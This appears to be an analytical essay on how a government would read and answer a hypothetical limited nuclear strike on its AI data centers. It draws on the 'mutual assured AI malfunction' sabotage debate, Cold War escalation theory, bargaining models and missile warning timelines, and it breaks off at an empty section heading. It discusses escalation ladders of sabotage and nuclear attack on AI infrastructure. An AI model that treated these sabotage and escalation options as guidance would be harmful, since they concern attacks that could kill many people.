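# How a State Would Read and Answer a Nuclear Strike Confined to Its AI Facilities

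## The question and the nuclear terms it needs

A nuclear strike confined to AI facilities is a hypothetical attack in which one state uses a few nuclear weapons against a rival's AI facilities and spares everything else. AI facilities are the data centers that train and run advanced AI, the power supply for those centers, and the plants that make their chips. A campus is a site with a large group of AI data centers. Compute is the stock of specialized chips that a state has available for training and running AI, and a good deal of it is concentrated at a few campuses.

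No state has launched a nuclear strike confined to a rival's AI facilities. In the simplest case, a nuclear state would fire four warheads at four of a rival's AI campuses, hit nothing else, and announce that its attack was over. The two main versions are a US strike on China and a Chinese strike on the United States, because these two countries lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons. In both versions, the attacker wants to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the others.

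The government that was attacked must then judge whether the strike is over, what it has lost, and what to hit in return. Each answer affects the others. Leaders can take days to reply if they believe the announcement, but may feel they have only minutes if they doubt it. Even a government that believes it might respond as forcefully as it would to an attack on its nuclear forces if it regards its AI project as a matter of national survival. It could respond without nuclear weapons, retaliate in kind (here, by striking the attacker's own AI facilities), or launch a much larger attack.

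### What the victim would be afraid of

A government can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate only if it expects some of its weapons to survive. The weapons that can survive an attack and hit back make up its second-strike force, and missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, because a first strike is suicidal as long as the other side can still do unacceptable damage afterwards. Four warheads on four AI campuses would by themselves leave either country's second-strike force largely or wholly intact.

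A state attacked this way would fear that more warheads were coming. A disarming attack aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them, so it targets missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. Disarming a large arsenal takes many warheads, so four explosions at data centers would not look much like a disarming attack unless the victim took them for the start of one. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut its control of nuclear forces, so that the surviving weapons never get an order to fire. It might need only a handful of warheads, which makes it harder to rule out when warning systems show a small attack.

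Planners who feared these attacks wanted the option of launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined during the Cold War as launching missiles after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, traces how the United States adopted it. The Carter administration wrote the option into the war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack. The option stayed in place, and a Reagan directive later said that the United States would not rely on it irrevocably but should keep Soviet planners unsure.

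According to a Congressional Research Service primer, a long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack, holding conferences and transmitting orders take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The primer also gives reasons why a president need not always hurry. A more measured attack might allow more time, bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and submarine missiles might survive. A strike on four campuses would be a more measured attack and might allow that extra time, provided the president can tell that only four warheads are coming and where they are headed. Making that judgment from sensor data is called attack assessment.

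A limited nuclear strike is the use of a few nuclear weapons on chosen targets while the attacker holds back most of its arsenal. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* records a blunter name for this kind of fighting, "sending signals with pain". American war plans of the 1960s offered the president little besides all-out attack. In January 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger announced smaller options against military targets, meant to leave room for a negotiated settlement. An attacker who hits four campuses and stops is also counting on room to negotiate. The weapons it holds back give the victim a reason to settle, but also a reason to doubt that the attack is over.

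### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

Interest in the case grew out of a proposal that does not involve a nuclear attack. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in such AI into lasting dominance, and that because every state knows this, none would openly seek that dominance. The three named this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

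The proposed steps escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical attack on the data centers), and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues thought kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary", and none of the steps is nuclear. The proposal also calls for states to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and to build data centers in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

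The main reply came within weeks from Wildeford and Delaney, two analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective: a clear red line, attacks the victim can see coming, attackers it can identify, retaliatory forces that survive, retaliation that gets through, weapons that stay under their owners' control, and a shared understanding of all this. They find that MAIM lacks the clear red line, the visible attacks, the identifiable attackers and the shared understanding, and they consider the other three features doubtful. A state can add compute in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. It can also rebuild a wrecked data center or move the training run to another site.

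Their most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be credible. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival may set off an escalation that ends in nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination. If so, they would not carry out the threat.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that the critics had judged MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states disrupt a project once they see it as an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. They also proposed a red line, the point at which a rival lets a huge fleet of AIs carry out AI research without human involvement, each generation engineering the next. They wrote that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence,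 which would leave time to act. They argued that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal.

Much of this argument depends on the word "preemption". The University of Illinois glossary defines preemption as striking when an enemy attack is imminent or under way, and preventive attack as striking when an enemy attack might only become possible in the future. Four warheads on four campuses would be a preventive attack by that definition, unless a bid for superintelligence is something close to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a bid can count as an act of war. The attacked state would be very unlikely to agree, and its view would shape its response.

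Their response addresses the objections about red lines and attribution better than the one about escalation, because blaming the race does not explain what a sabotaged state would do next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. They conclude that a regime of mutual sabotage and a race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but that they cannot determine which raises it more.

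An attacker may also have its facts wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, infer a sprint for superintelligence and activate their sabotage plans, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If a strike followed such a mistake, a government that knew its campuses held no superintelligence project would struggle to explain the attack and might look for another purpose behind it.

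### From sabotage to nuclear weapons

These authors are writing about cyberattack and conventional weapons, and they mention nuclear war mostly as something that sabotage might provoke. A saboteur who uses nuclear warheads is an extension of their argument, and Delaney, one of the critics, has taken it part of the way. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, his later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), sets out a longer escalation ladder for a Chinese campaign against American AI. It starts with cyberattacks, followed by unattributed sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The top rung, which would not be confined to AI, is a set of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

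Delaney thinks each step up in severity is much less likely than the one before, and expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage. A nuclear strike on four campuses would then come after milder measures had failed, and the victim would judge the attacker's promise to stop with months of hostile acts in mind. Russia could also be the attacker. Delaney suggests it may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

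In the essay, Delaney also estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it acts and sets American AI back by at least six months at about 60%. If that happens, he sees about a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is roughly 25%. These are one analyst's judgments, and they cover every kind of attack on the ladder. The third estimate is about how the victim would respond, and there is no reason to think it would still be 60% after a nuclear explosion on American soil.

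A state might use nuclear weapons because there are too many targets to destroy by other means. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr states that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr offers this as proof that the threat of sabotage is not credible, and recommends restraint and resilience instead. But a leader convinced that the rival project must be stopped could conclude that nuclear weapons are necessary. The number of targets is also a reason against the four-warhead strike, which would leave most of them standing. The victim's analysts could see this too, and might conclude that an attacker serious about ending the project had not finished attacking.

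Another reason applies only to the Chinese version. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and the DF-5B, do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. If a conventional attack on American data centers looked nuclear while the missiles were in flight, China would take on much of the risk of a nuclear attack without its destructive power.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Risking a nuclear war is different from starting one, and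 the paper does not argue that a state would fire first.

Data centers have already been physically attacked. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). A report by the American think tank CNAS has also raised the idea of military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

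### What can count as evidence

With no case to study, anyone who wants to know how a victim would read and answer such a strike has to work from indirect evidence:

- Strategic theory can show what would make a promise to stop believable, and what would undermine it.
- The technical record of warning systems, false alarms included, can show what the victim would know before the warheads landed and in the hours after.
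- The location and the customers of AI facilities can show whether an attack on them could hit AI alone.
- Official nuclear doctrine can show which kinds of loss governments have said might draw a nuclear reply.
- Government spending and statements on AI can show how near leaders come to treating it as a matter of survival.
- Past attacks on nuclear programs and forces can show how real governments answered when an enemy hit something they held vital.
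- War games and surveys can show which replies people choose after a limited nuclear attack, though nobody in them stands to lose a city.
- The attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026 can show how states respond when conventional weapons hit this kind of target.
- Estimates of the attacker's own compute and chip supply can show whether retaliation in kind would gain the victim anything.

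## What strategic theory says about limits and promises in nuclear war

An attacker that fires four warheads at AI campuses and announces that it has finished wants its victim to believe that no more warheads are coming. It also wants the victim to believe that, if the victim holds back, the attacker will not later use its remaining weapons, or the AI it continues to build, against it. Cold War strategists argued for decades about whether a nuclear war could stop at such a limit. Later work on bargaining addresses the promise of restraint and gives the victim reasons to doubt it even when the attacker is honest.

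### The case that limits can hold

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that enemies can settle on a limit without talking. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The booth stands out, even if it may not be the best place to meet, and each person expects the other to notice it too. Warring states look for limits that stand out in the same way. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas in battle. Both sides could recognize a rule of "no gas" without talking, but they would have had to negotiate a rule that allowed a little gas in some places.

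By this standard, "AI facilities only" is a fairly good limit because it names a kind of target. A limit of four warheads is poor, since four is no more natural a stopping point than five or twelve. The attacker has also crossed the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which Schelling thought stood out most. The two sides now need a new line, and so far only the attacker has proposed one.

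In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, set out a ladder of 44 rungs from diplomatic crisis to all-out war. One of the nuclear rungs is an attack on valuable property, such as a dam or a uranium enrichment plant, and a strike on an AI campus would be close to this. A few rungs higher are reciprocal reprisals. Each side answers a strike with one of about the same size, which helps both governments tell a reply from an escalation, and the exchange continues until one side gives way.

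Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, went further in *How to Live with the Bomb and Survive* (1960). He proposed that a state planning to destroy an enemy city give notice so that the inhabitants could leave, and declare in advance that it would let the enemy destroy one of its own cities of the same size. Few states would start an exchange on those terms, and any exchange that did start would have an obvious end. An attacker following Szilard would invite its rival to destroy four of the attacker's campuses in return and promise not to retaliate. This would make its promise to stop much easier to believe, but the attacker would give up much of the lead it had attacked to protect.

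### The case that they would break down

Each of these schemes requires both governments to be able to follow the fighting, talk to the enemy and hold their own forces back. Desmond Ball, an Australian defense scholar, doubted that governments could keep doing this in a nuclear war. Lin (1983) condensed Ball's paper *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* for an online discussion group, under the same title. For massive retaliation, the command system has to survive only long enough to send one order, but in a controlled war it has to keep working for much longer while leaders negotiate and choose which targets to strike and when.

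Ball examined the American command system part by part. The terminals of the hot line to Moscow were in the fixed command centers, so an attack on Washington would cut it just when leaders needed it. Command aircraft had to land eventually. Natural gas flares had temporarily blinded two American satellites in 1975. Ball calculated that 2% of Soviet warheads could leave the system unable to support a coordinated, measured response.

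Leaders whose equipment still worked would face other pressures. The public might demand revenge or recoil from the deaths, officers might quietly obstruct an order they disliked, and a president who expected to lose the command posts might use the weapons before that happened. Ball concluded that in practice leaders would have to choose between large-scale retaliation and no response.

Most of Ball's technical argument applies to the later rounds of an exchange, when the victim has to consider whether the next warheads will hit its command posts. It does not apply to the first hours after a strike on four campuses, because Ball did not claim that a few explosions would bring down the command system, and this attack would spare the command centers and the hot line. The political pressures would exist from the start. Ball assumed that nuclear strikes would follow large-scale conventional fighting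 with many dead. A strike on data centers might come without such a war, in which case leaders would face less accumulated anger but would also have had less time to prepare.

Robert Jervis objected to the idea that nuclear war can be controlled. Gavin's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* credits him with doing more than any other scholar to explain the role of nuclear weapons in American policy. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis argued that planners were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. An army that wins a conventional war can protect its country from the loser's retaliation, but a nuclear power cannot, however successful its limited strikes are, so the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk of mutual destruction. On this view, a limited strike frightens people because it might escalate out of control, and it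 would lose much of its coercive effect if both sides were certain that it could not.

Schelling wrote about "the threat that leaves something to chance", but he also thought that a shared danger gives enemies a reason to look for somewhere to stop. Costlow (2023), writing in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, adds that pessimism may be self-fulfilling. Leaders who are sure that a nuclear war cannot stay limited have little reason to hold back once one has begun. In a later paper, *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (2024), Costlow notes that adversaries differ in their values, goals and appetite for risk. A limit that one government would respect may mean little to another. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, is more skeptical, arguing that deterrence concepts become hard to believe once officers turn them into operational plans, and that this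 is most true of plans for limited nuclear war.

No one has tested either position in a war between nuclear powers. Schelling's case is strongest at the first stopping point, when both governments still have working command systems and only one side has fired. Ball's and Jervis's objections grow stronger with each further round of strikes. A victim that wants the limit to hold therefore has reason to avoid starting a long series of matched strikes.

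### Powell's model of limited retaliation

Strategists long struggled to explain how a state could credibly threaten nuclear war when carrying out the threat would be suicidal. One answer was brinkmanship, in which each state raises the risk of an unlimited war and waits for the other to back down. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modeled a different answer, in which a state deliberately inflicts limited damage to make its threats of further damage more credible.

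Powell treats this as sequential bargaining with incomplete information. Two states in a dispute take turns, and on its turn a state can give way, inflict limited damage, or launch an all-out attack. If it inflicts limited damage, the other state faces the same choice. Neither knows the other's resolve, meaning how much it would suffer before giving way, but each can learn from what the other does. A state that accepts the harm of another round is probably more determined than one that hesitates. In the AI case, the attacker has already moved, and it is the victim's turn.

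A simplified, one-round calculation shows why a small punishment can make sense when a large one does not. Suppose the victim would gain a value of *v* if the attacker backed down, perhaps by agreeing to halt its own AI project. Let *p* be the chance that a reply makes the attacker back down, and *c* the damage the victim suffers if the attacker strikes again instead. The reply is worth making if

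p × v > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *c* / (*v* + *c*). If the stake is worth 10 and another limited strike would cost 6, the victim should reply if it sees a better than 37.5% chance of success. If the reply is an all-out attack and the answer to it would cost 1,000, the chance of success has to exceed 99%.

The real chance would be close to zero. In his later book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, Powell argues that limited punishment is crucially different because it leaves the enemy with something to lose, and fear of losing it may restrain the enemy's reply. An enemy that has lost everything has little or no reason for restraint. A victim with four ruined campuses still has its cities, its government and most of its economy, so restraint is possible by Powell's reasoning.

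In the 1989 model, states prefer relatively small options, which fits an attacker that chooses four campuses over forty. Smaller options may also make a nuclear exchange more likely, because a strike that risks smaller losses is easier to justify. In the calculation above, cutting *c* from 6 to 2 lowers the required chance of success from 37.5% to about 17%. Uncertainty can strengthen deterrence, since an attacker that doesn't know how determined its victim is must allow for strong resolve.

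Powell also finds that strikes on the enemy's military forces are desirable even if they cannot reduce the total damage the enemy could do. A victim following this advice would aim its reply at missile bases or submarine ports rather than at the attacker's data centers. The attacker could easily mistake that reply for the start of a disarming attack. Powell's bargaining model assumes that each side knows what the other has just done, which might be the first assumption to fail in a real exchange.

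### Whether restraint would be rewarded

A victim with something left to lose will hold back only if it expects restraint to save it. As the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf points out, Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat of massive destruction can deter only if it carries an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies. Another political scientist, Reid Pauly, calls this promise coercive assurance. His article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), summarized on the website of Brown University's Watson Institute, describes an assurance dilemma in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable makes its promise less believable. Four nuclear explosions on a rival's soil would do more than almost any other action to make a threat believable and a promise of restraint doubtful.

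*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) uses the dilemma to explain why powerful states' threats so often fail. Estimates of the success rate of American threats range from 18% to 31%. The usual explanation for failure is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or thought it could bear the pain. Pauly argues that targets also defy threats they fully believe when they expect to suffer whatever they do. For example, Saddam Hussein concluded in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating.

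The AI case is more complicated because the attacker wants the victim not to rebuild, as well as not to retaliate. An attacker bent on keeping the project stopped cannot sincerely promise never to strike again, because the threat of another strike deters rebuilding. It can promise at most not to strike again while the campuses stay in ruins. Pauly treats excessive demands as a separate cause of failure, because "targets do not commit suicide for fear of death". A victim that regards its AI project as a matter of survival might see accepting the attacker's terms as suicide, even if it trusted the attacker to keep them.

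Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying. Diplomacy can be a cover for war, as when Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding to fight. A coercer may have other demands tied to the same threat, and after a Chinese strike American leaders would wonder whether the next demand would concern Taiwan. When several states are making threats, satisfying one does not bind the others. Compliance can also give away information. If the victim let inspectors into its surviving data centers to prove it was not rebuilding, it would show the attacker what to hit next.

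An attacker could ease some of these fears by tying its strike to one demand and showing that it controls any ally who might strike separately. It could also tell the victim what it already knows about the AI project, so that compliance reveals nothing new. The United States and Britain did much of this with Libya. They kept out parties that might spoil a deal and privately shared intelligence about Libya's nuclear purchases. Muammar Qaddafi suspected that they meant to disarm Libya and attack anyway, but he gave up the nuclear program in 2003. The assurance was enough to secure the deal, but it did not bind later American and British governments, whose airpower helped to topple him eight years later.

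### What a sincere promise cannot bind

Pauly's subject is a target's fear of punishment now, while *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) is about what happens to a bargain when one side becomes stronger later. The article starts from the point that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. States may still fight because they misjudge each other or, even when they understand each other well, because neither can bind itself to keep the bargain.

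Powell illustrates the difference with the years before the Second World War. Britain began the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted. War became more likely as that uncertainty cleared, because Britain learned that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. The same could happen after a strike on AI campuses. With perfect warning systems, the victim might be convinced that only four warheads were coming and still have a reason to fight.

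In the model, two states share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can go to war, after which the winner takes the whole flow, less a fraction *d* that the fighting destroys. One state is rising and the other is declining. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer the declining one at least as much as the declining state could expect from fighting now. The rising state can hand over everything in the current period. For later periods, it can credibly offer only what remains after it keeps the share it could then win in a war, because it would never accept less. If the current and future offers together are worth less to the declining state than fighting now, it attacks.

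Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war. If both states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war reduces to

Δ × (1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is the cost of fighting. If fighting destroys 10% of the benefits, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 points.

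In this model, an attacker whose own compute survives is the rising state. It keeps training better systems while its victim rebuilds, and in two years it may be able to make demands it cannot make today. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the general problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its position, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

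The attacker may well mean it when it says "we have finished." *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) reports that the standard models predict rising states will not go to war, since peace lets them keep growing. The strike has reversed the two countries' positions and made the attacker the rising state, so it would be expected to say this. But its sincerity does little to reassure the victim. Before the strike, the attacker feared what its rival's AI would be able to do and would not rely on promises. The victim now has the same fear about the attacker, and has just seen the attacker respond to that fear with a nuclear strike.

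Powell describes two other pressures the victim would face. First, a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the danger. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union, wondering whether an unending burden of deterrence might "drive us to war". A victim that rebuilt its data centers would have to guard, harden and disperse them for as long as the attacker remained hostile. Second, leaders may choose a war that is bad for the country if fighting and winning would improve their chances of staying in office.

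### When the argument fails

Under the condition for war, if war destroys half or more of the benefits, the shift in power would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and China would almost certainly be that destructive, so in this model no lead in AI is large enough to make such a war worth starting. The commitment problem can therefore justify a reply only if total destruction stays low, which depends on the limits that Ball and Jervis doubted.

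Even a limited reply has to accomplish something. In Powell's model, war ends the dispute because the winner eliminates the loser. A few warheads fired in return would eliminate neither state, so they would help only if they slowed the attacker's AI enough to stop the shift in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) find a related gap in the theory, which can explain why a war starts but has trouble explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem and allows peace to return. Whether the victim could destroy enough of the attacker's compute is a practical question outside the theory.

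If the attacker also stopped its own AI project, the expected shift in power would shrink, and so would the victim's reason to fight. Announcing a halt would not be enough, because the victim fears what the attacker will be able to do, and idle chips can be put back to work within days. The attacker would have to give up compute in a way it could not quickly reverse, for example by dismantling chips in front of the victim's inspectors. A government that attacked because it thought nobody could control superintelligence might accept those terms, but one that attacked to win the race would have to give up its goal.

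The argument is also weaker if the attacker's advantage grows slowly. Building on work by the political scientist James Fearon, Powell examines bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. If each concession shifts the balance only a little, the declining state keeps conceding and never fights. War comes when one concession produces a jump in power. If fighting destroys a fixed share *d* of the benefits, that jump has to be at least *d* / (1 − *d*). A steady lead in chips might therefore provoke no reply, while the prospect of AI soon taking over AI research might provoke one. However, the dissertation *Commitment and conflict* derives a broader condition under which relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war.

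A growing lead in AI must also give the attacker power over the victim. If the victim's submarines will be as safe in two years as they are today, the victim can still answer the attacker's demands by threatening nuclear retaliation. Whether AI could ever disarm a nuclear state is disputed, and governments may act on their fears before anyone knows the answer. Secure submarines also reduce the pressure to strike first. Powell shows that a large first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that chooses to bargain gives its enemy the chance to strike first. When neither side can disarm the other, that advantage is small.

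Finally, the commitment problem is worst between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. China, with its large AI industry, could gain much more from the pause after a strike than Russia, the other possible attacker that Delaney named. The United States could gain at least as much from a strike on China. Russia has little compute and could not pull far ahead after a strike, so the United States would have less reason to fear what Russian AI might do in two years, though Americans could still doubt that Russia had finished attacking.

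### Restraint before a strike

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, aims to prevent the situation from arising. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. The two governments could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

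Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and the other three parts of the proposal do not depend on them. Better intelligence about the rival's progress would reduce the chance of a strike based on a mistake. Continued investment would keep either country from falling decisively behind. The central part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending AI facilities and building spare capacity. In Powell's terms, these measures reduce the shift in power that a strike could cause. They would also help after a strike, since a victim that had lost only a small part of its compute could wait before replying. But if facilities were dispersed, an attacker still determined to stop the project would need more warheads, and a larger attack would be harder to recognize as limited.

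The proposal also depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. A commitment problem is least likely to end in war under those conditions. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would make war more likely, because one or both sides could then face strategic defeat. Perceptions of such a threshold matter as much as the facts, and a government that has already used nuclear weapons to stop a rival's AI project evidently believed that one was near.

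The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also models the race as a game, in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a larger benefit for being first. When that benefit outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate, even though both might do better by slowing down together. When the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race.

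*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. In its first version of the game, the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging no matter what the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse and the situation less stable. Repeated play often has the opposite effect in a prisoner's dilemma, helping players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating.

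The last version includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that do not do what their makers intended. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. After a strike, an attacker could cite the same dangers and propose that neither country build superintelligence. The victim would have more reason to listen if the attacker first shut down its own campuses.

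## What warning systems could tell the victim, and when

A government under attack would probably detect the missiles with its own sensors before it heard any promise from the attacker to stop. Those sensors can count missiles, show where they came from and estimate where they will land. But the victim of a strike on four AI campuses would most need to know what the attacker plans to do next, which sensors cannot show.

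### From launch to detonation

Suppose the United States fires four land-based missiles, with one warhead each, at four Chinese campuses. The flight takes about 30 minutes. For the first few minutes, infrared satellites can detect the intense heat of the rocket motors. The Department of Defense (2025), in its annual report to Congress on China's military, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Chinese officers would then know that four missiles had left the United States, but only roughly where they were going, because a missile's path is not settled until its motors stop.

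After that, the missile is much cooler and harder to follow by its heat, so ground radar does most of the tracking. Radar cannot detect anything below the horizon, so it picks up warheads late. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale puts the warning from the first American radars of this kind at about 15 minutes, or halfway through the flight. Radar confirms by a different physical method that the missiles exist, and it measures their paths well enough to predict where they will land.

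A predicted impact area may contain a campus, a power station and an air base, and officers would have to guess which of them the attacker meant to hit. The guess would be fairly easy if all four tracks led to places far from any missile silo or command post, but much harder if one led toward a missile field.

The number of warheads can also stay uncertain for most of the flight. Satellites count missiles, and some missiles carry several warheads that can hit separate targets. Radar can count the warheads only after they separate from the missile. Their yield, or explosive power, stays unknown until they explode. Narang (2018) points out in *The Discrimination Problem* that no warning system can tell a warhead set for 20 kilotons from an identical-looking one set for hundreds.

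The warheads explode at about minute 30. Flash detectors on US GPS satellites can locate a nuclear explosion almost at once, and reports from the ground would describe the damage over the following hours. Even then, a small explosion does not prove that the attacker chose a small weapon. Narang notes that a 20-kiloton explosion might come from a much larger weapon whose second stage had failed.

The victim would now know roughly what it had lost. It would not know whether more missiles were coming, because no sensor can detect an order to fire again an hour later. The main evidence of the attacker's plans would be its own announcement, which the victim would have to verify. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that an adversary could use deepfake audio or video to fabricate statements by political or military leaders in a crisis. A message over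 the hotline would be more convincing than a video on the internet.

### Submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers

A submarine close to the victim's coast would cut the warning time sharply. pimpale estimates that its missiles would take about 10 minutes to reach targets 3,000 kilometers inland and less than five to reach the coast. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to take in a warning and respond. On those figures, the victim could not launch its own missiles before the first warheads landed, and would decide how to respond after four explosions had been recorded.

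A Chinese submarine attack on the United States might give more warning. In July 2026 China fired a submarine missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) says a missile with that range could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. It also cites a Pentagon estimate that the longer-range JL-3 has replaced every deployed JL-2. A JL-3 fired from waters near China would have to cross the Pacific, so the warning time would be closer to that for a land-based missile. Only a submarine that had already crossed the ocean undetected could strike within 10 minutes.

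A submarine launch is also harder to attribute. Long (2018), in *Discrimination Details Matter*, notes that American and British submarines draw Trident missiles from a common pool, and that an enemy detecting a launch in the Atlantic could not tell which navy had fired. An attacker that announces its strike removes this doubt, but only after the launch.

Cruise missiles might give no warning. They fly too low for distant radars to detect, and their engines give off far less heat than a rocket. pimpale writes that no current warning system can detect that heat from space. The first sign of an attack could be an explosion at a campus. The victim would then not have to decide whether to launch before impact, but its sensors would be less informative afterwards. When an attacker uses ballistic missiles, clear satellite and radar screens mean that no second wave is on its way yet, but they mean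 little if the attacker has just shown that it can get cruise missiles past those sensors.

Bombers are slower and can turn back, and air defense radars have a better chance of finding them. Like many cruise missiles, they can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so a victim that spotted them would not know which kind of attack it faced. Analysts disagree about how dangerous that is. Narang thinks an enemy is less likely to mistake a single cruise missile for an all-out attack, because it flies differently from a ballistic missile and carries only one warhead. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a Chinese expert who argued that uncertainty over a Tomahawk missile's warhead might push countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. Narang's point seems stronger for a strike on four campuses, since a few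 cruise missiles would look like the conventional attacks that states already expect in war, though the risk grows if the victim detects them near its nuclear forces.

### American, Chinese and Russian systems in 2026

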